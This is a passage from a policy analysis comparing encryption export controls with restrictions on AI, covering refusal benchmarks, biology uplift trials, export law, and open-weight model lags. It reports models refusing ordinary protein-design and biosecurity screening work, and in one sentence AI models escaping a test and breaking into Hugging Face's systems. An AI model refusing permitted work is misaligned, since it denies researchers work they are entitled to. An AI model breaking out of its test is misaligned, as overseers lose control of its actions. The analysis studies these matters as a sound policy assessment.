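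Working researchers have a harder time than these figures indicate. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording. The target was an ordinary human protein in one version, a protein from a worrying germ in another, and one from a toxin or an especially dangerous organism in the third.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the tasks involving ordinary human proteins, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%. Three older Claude models refused about a third, and the other thirteen models refused at most 6%. The older Claude models also refused every task in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7 turned away many more legitimate researchers without blocking any more tasks in that group. Even refusals in that group may be mistakes, since a protein that binds to a toxin could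 treat poisoning.

Opus 4.7 wrongly refused only 21% of the permitted questions in *BioTIER*. The rate was probably lower because many of those questions asked for explanations, while Weidener and colleagues asked for designs. A student may hardly notice the safeguards that stop a drug developer. A single refusal can also halt an automated project in which each step depends on the one before.

Refusals also hinder some people who are trying to prevent misuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could check 200 biological sequences, 100 of them harmless and 100 standing in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 and 71. Both models refused more often on the sequences that a safety check most needs to catch.

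Trusted access can reduce these drawbacks for people who qualify. In the chemistry tests of *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, rarely refused because it has weaker safeguards. Another model, Muse Spark 1.1, refused nearly everything, including almost all the harmless compounds.

### How much help people get

Whether the benefits of restricting AI systems justify these drawbacks depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the other tools available. Researchers measure it by comparing how well one group does with AI and the internet and how well another does with only the internet.

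Early studies found that AI gave people little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Later models helped more. A comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

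Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that some of these trials had only 8 to 10 participants. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems where the team could compare them.

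The AI systems often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty finding sensitive information despite the safeguards. Companies have since strengthened the safeguards on some models, so that figure may now be out of date.

The best test of laboratory work, as opposed to solving problems on a screen, is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Half had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

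Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and generally got further through each task before failing. Combining all the results, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

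This is good evidence against a very large uplift in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given them bad advice. This was another cause of failure besides the obvious explanation that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method for joining them before doing any laboratory work. In the original trial, 56 people in the AI group were counted as asking for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong ones,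 and only 29 went on to use the right fragments with the right method.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift. But the newest models still aren't reliable. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% on designing similar experiments in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026). It rarely lacked the basic knowledge but left out checks that an experienced biologist would make automatically.

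The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test of two recent models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people wrote laboratory plans, ten with each model, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but a comparison between two AI models with only twenty people is too little evidence for that conclusion.

### When an answer counts as an export

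Export law may also cover an individual answer from an AI model, and the legal argument for that is stronger than the one for restricting access to a whole model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the State Department's arms rules and the Commerce Department's rules both define controlled information by what people need it for, so a working design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

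The Law Reform Institute, which wants the government to address the problem, tested models from four leading American developers. It asked plain questions and used no tricks, and every model produced information that an expert thought the arms rules would probably cover. The institute didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and it didn't disclose which weapons it had asked about.

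If such an answer goes to a foreigner, the exporter is probably the company that runs the model, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. It could owe civil penalties even if it never intended the export and the user deceived it.

Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, because controlling it would be futile and would hinder research and debate. The Commerce Department's exemption covers anything available to the public without limits on sharing it, including material on ordinary websites. The exemption in the arms rules is narrower and lists particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research.

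The hard case is an answer that combines public facts in a new way. Suppose ten published papers each describe one part of a process, some contradict others, and only a specialist would know which to believe. Anyone may send all ten papers abroad. But if a model picks out the reliable parts and puts them in order, it has written something that nobody has published, and sending it privately to one user doesn't count as publishing it.

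A licence could still protect something when every fact in the answer is public, because the reader also gains the specialist's judgment, which may be exactly what they lacked. Judge Richey accepted a similar argument about the work that Phil Karn's floppy disk saved its users. But this reasoning could also apply to a scientist who reads ten papers and emails a summary to a colleague in another country. Neither department had issued clear guidance when Just Security published its article.

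Companies would struggle to obey such a rule. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, but a model replies in seconds. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A company that blocked everything that might be controlled would make its model much less useful to engineers and scientists.

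### How the rules can hinder safety testing

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it dangerous questions and discuss the answers. Many of the best testers are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that showing the results to a British colleague in California can be a deemed export to Britain. Test results are confidential, so the exemption for public information generally doesn't apply.

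An export licence can take a month or more, but companies often try to finish testing within weeks. They can delay the model, leave foreign experts out of the testing or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation.

The problem is smaller for information on the Commerce Department's list. Much of it can be shared without a licence with citizens of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The arms rules are stricter, because their exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia don't cover information about biological weapons. Another rule forbids Americans to help develop such weapons anywhere, and a cautious researcher might worry that it covers testing a model.

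Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, which give companies a reason to find out what their models will tell foreigners. They propose written guidance, faster licences and a narrow exemption for approved testers who keep records and submit to audits. This seems sensible, because these rules could stop a company from using the people most likely to find a problem, whereas the export rules for encryption never prevented academics from attacking ciphers at home.

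### From instructions to a working tool

A published cipher is close to a finished tool. Anyone with a computer and some programming skill can turn the description into software, test it the same day and give others perfect copies. For example, volunteers rebuilt PGP from a printed book.

Instructions for producing a pathogen leave much more to be done. The reader also needs the right materials, equipment, practical skill and time to recover from failed experiments. In the laboratory trial, 29 of the 77 people with AI (38%) used the right fragments and method in the DNA task, but only 12 of those 29 (41%) got it to work. Overall, 16% of the 77 succeeded.

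If the models had given everyone perfect instructions and the same 41% had then succeeded, about 32 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even if it is right, most novices with perfect instructions would still fail at this task, which is only one of several. With a cipher, close to 100% of people with correct instructions succeed, because the computer carries out the steps.

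Restricting the text therefore achieves less in biology than it would with a cipher. It still has some value, because better instructions could more than double the number of people who succeed, and one success could be a catastrophe. A leak also does less damage, because sellers can still refuse to supply dangerous DNA and laboratories can still control who uses their equipment. Restrictions are probably most useful for answers that replace an expert's judgment, such as explanations of why an experiment failed, because both groups in the trial had access to published descriptions and nearly everyone still failed.

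Practical skill may be a weaker barrier than it seems. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. Their employer, SecureBio, also took part in several of the studies above, so these findings are less independent of one another than they appear.

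Software exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, are much more like the cipher. An attacker can try one on their own computer, see at once whether it works, and ask the model to fix it if it doesn't. Copying it costs nothing. The attacker still has to find a vulnerable target and get past its other defences, but doesn't need special materials or have to keep cells alive. The secret attacks on internet cryptography may be similar, if they are practical enough to turn into programs.

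Blocking an exploit prevents more of the harm than blocking a laboratory protocol, but usually for a shorter time. Once defenders fix the flaw, the exploit no longer works against anyone who installs the update. No equivalent fix can make a population immune to a new virus, so a dangerous protocol may need to be blocked for decades.

Automation is making some biology more like software. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, corrected them in response to error messages, and assembled DNA in all three attempts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can also do some biological design work by themselves.

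Some developers try to limit misuse of biological design software by publishing only part of how it works. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can fill in the rest. If they can, withholding the software will protect people for less time.

AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai, already turns ordinary written requests into experiments. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built it, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Someone trying to misuse such a laboratory would need less skill than the novices in the trial, but would still have to get access to it.

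## Which lessons carry over to AI

Whether a lesson from cryptography applies to AI depends on what someone wants to restrict. It could be a training run, a file of weights, a research idea or a model's answer about a virus, and these have little in common.

### Seven features that mattered

Encryption software was cheap to write and almost free to copy. Few customers wanted it at first, and it mainly protected the people who used it. The agencies that lost intelligence because of it could only look for other sources. Officials could at least recognise strong encryption by counting the bits in the key.

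The table shows how AI scores on the same features. A plus sign marks a feature that makes control easier or reduces its downsides, a minus sign marks one that makes control harder, and ± marks one that could do either.

| | Copying it | Producing it independently | Capable producers | Commercial demand | Protects or harms | Can people fix the danger? | Can a regulator recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
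| Encryption software, 1990s | – Free | – Cheap | – Many | ± Weak, then strong | – Mainly protects | – No | + By key length |
| Frontier training | + Needs its own chips | + Very expensive | + A few companies | – Strong | ± Both | ± Partly | ± By size, not danger |
| Open-weight models | – Free | + Very expensive | ± A few, but in rival countries | – Strong | ± Both | ± Partly | ± By testing before release |
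| Research ideas | – Free | – Often cheap | – Thousands of people | – Strong | ± Both | – Rarely | – Rarely |
| AI answers | – Free | ± Cheap with a capable model | ± Anyone with access to one | + Weak for the most dangerous | ± Depends on the question | ± Software yes, viruses no | ± In clear cases |

Research ideas are most like encryption, and frontier training is least like it. The signs shouldn't be added up, though, because one feature can cancel several others. For example, once somebody publishes a model's weights, the cost of training no longer matters to the people who download them.

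The biggest change since the 1990s is in demand. The encryption controls worked partly because most customers didn't care enough to look for an alternative, but AI customers plainly do. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that one company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

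It is also harder than with cryptography to say whether a capable model does more to protect or to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. A critic quoted in the same article objected that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

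Software flaws can be fixed, but publishing the fix may reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3, a later version of the same model, turned repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A published repair is a much better hint than the one Rivest and his colleagues got from Diffie and Hellman's paper.

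Regulators have no equivalent of key length for AI. The 2025 rule on weights used the obvious candidate, the amount of computation used in training, and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls both figures speculative. If the estimates are right, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability.

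Testing a finished model works better than reviewing a research idea, if the testing happens in time. British and American government testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to stop the release. The reviewers of Rivest's grant proposal discovered that no such test exists for a research idea.

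### How quickly others catch up

Researchers usually measure how far behind an open-weight model is by finding the first closed model that scored as high and counting the days since its release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

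Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
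| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The gap shows no clear trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability grew slightly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

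The true lags may be longer than these. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, and the company may have been using the model for some time before then. The withheld discoveries about internet cryptography came from models that nobody outside the two companies could use.

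Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, provides a more direct test. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived, and that attackers could easily get round GLM-5.3's safeguards.

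Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they may have overstated the match a little. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models that October. Still, Anthropic's restriction kept this level of ability from the public for only about five months, while the shortest lag in the cryptographic record was about two years.

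Five months is long enough to do useful work. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, but many organisations take longer than that to update their software.

### "Encryption controls failed, so AI controls will fail"

A week after the June 2026 directive, *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) included it in a history of "export controls that didn't stop anyone". The security company LMG Security (2026) wrote that "the model, like the math before it, is already global", so it told its customers to assume that attackers already had equivalent tools.

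The argument assumes that the encryption controls failed and that AI resembles encryption in whatever made them fail. The first assumption is doubtful, because the controls probably did delay the spread of strong encryption by some years. The second is weaker still, because someone who understood a published cipher could implement it in a few weeks, while someone who understands how language models work is still a long way from having Fable 5.2. LMG Security's advice is sensible for a company planning its defences, but it is wrong about the newest models for at least their first few months.

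The argument does hold for weights that are already public, and for any policy that needs to keep an ability from everyone for years. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a more careful version of it, which doesn't depend on cryptography, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling who gets an ability becomes less feasible as more developers can produce it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. Toner concludes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare for an ability that will spread anyway.

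### "AI needs scarce chips, so the precedent is irrelevant"

People who favour controls often reply that building advanced AI, unlike writing PGP, requires a data centre. AI chips are certainly concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The strongest models also run on their owners' servers, so a company can switch one off, as Anthropic did in June.

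Someone who wants a powerful model needs only enough chips to run one that somebody else has trained and published, so the premise that they must have the chips to train one is weak. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, take up 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fit in the memory of about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few people own that many, but anyone can rent them or pay a company that already has them. In AISI's tests, one attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

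Smaller models need less computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

A shortage of chips also slows rival developers less than their share of the world's supply suggests. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored only two points higher on Epoch's index. If the computation needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of three each year, ordinary progress would account for only about a 1.7-fold reduction over that time.

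Distillation may explain some of the rest, since the House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on abilities extracted from American models. The committee's chairmen want tougher policies towards China, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong. But if the committee is right, hosting a model doesn't fully contain its abilities. Smugglers also get around the chip restrictions, and Gomes describes one network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

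The cryptography precedent applies less well to a new closed model than to the open-weight model that matches it a few months later. Developers also choose whether to keep a model on their own servers or publish its weights. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon all published weights, and a chip shortage would not have stopped them once training was done.

### Why nuclear secrecy lasted longer

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of dangerous knowledge that governments managed to contain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that containment was "at least somewhat enforceable" because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, it took international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. When the US government gave up trying to suppress *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen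 bomb, the magazine's readers still lacked the materials to build one.

AI chips are a weaker barrier than bomb material because a trained model can be copied without the chips used to train it, while every bomb needs its own supply of material.

The nuclear comparison fits AI answers about pathogens better than it fits models, because suppliers can still refuse to sell the materials.

### Predictions

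If these comparisons are right, they should help predict later events. The first two predictions below use the index in Raschka's analysis. Fable 5.2 led that index in early December with a score of 368. The percentages are based on judgment rather than calculation.

| Prediction | Historical mechanism | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model will score at least 368 by the end of August 2027. | Outsiders rediscover something faster once they know it is possible. | 90% | No open-weight model reaches 368 by then. |
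| No open-weight model will lead the index before 2028. | Codebreaking stayed in a few agencies while it needed very expensive machines. | 85% | An open-weight model takes first place. |
| If the United States again cuts foreigners off from a leading model for over a month, they will turn to open-weight models. | German banks bought from Brokat when American browsers had weak encryption. | 80% | Foreign use of open-weight models grows no faster in the next three months. |
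| If the government starts a voluntary review of AI papers, the open-weight lag will grow by less than a month in the first year. | Authors could ignore the NSA, which objected to only two of the first 46 papers. | 85% | The lag grows by more than that with no new limits on chips or distillation. |
| The next lawsuit over an American restriction on an AI model will end without a final ruling on whether the restriction is constitutional. | Officials changed the encryption rules before Karn, Bernstein or Junger could get one. | 75% | A court issues such a ruling and it survives any appeal. |
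| In the next laboratory trial like the one in 2025, fewer than half of the novices with AI will finish the core tasks. | Knowing how a bomb works was little use without the material. | 80% | Half or more finish. |
| Outsiders will publish one of the withheld cryptographic weaknesses by the end of 2027. | Rivest's team took about five months once a paper had told them what to look for. | 60% | The year ends and nobody has. |

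The first prediction allows for a slowdown, since even a nine-month lag would end in August 2027. The second could turn out wrong without any breakthrough abroad if an American company that now keeps its best model closed published the weights.

The last prediction is the least certain because the known lags in cryptography range from two to sixteen years, and nobody outside a small group knows how hard these weaknesses are to find. Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish the method first, which would leave the prediction untested. If 2027 passes without a publication, a foreign intelligence agency may still have found the weaknesses.
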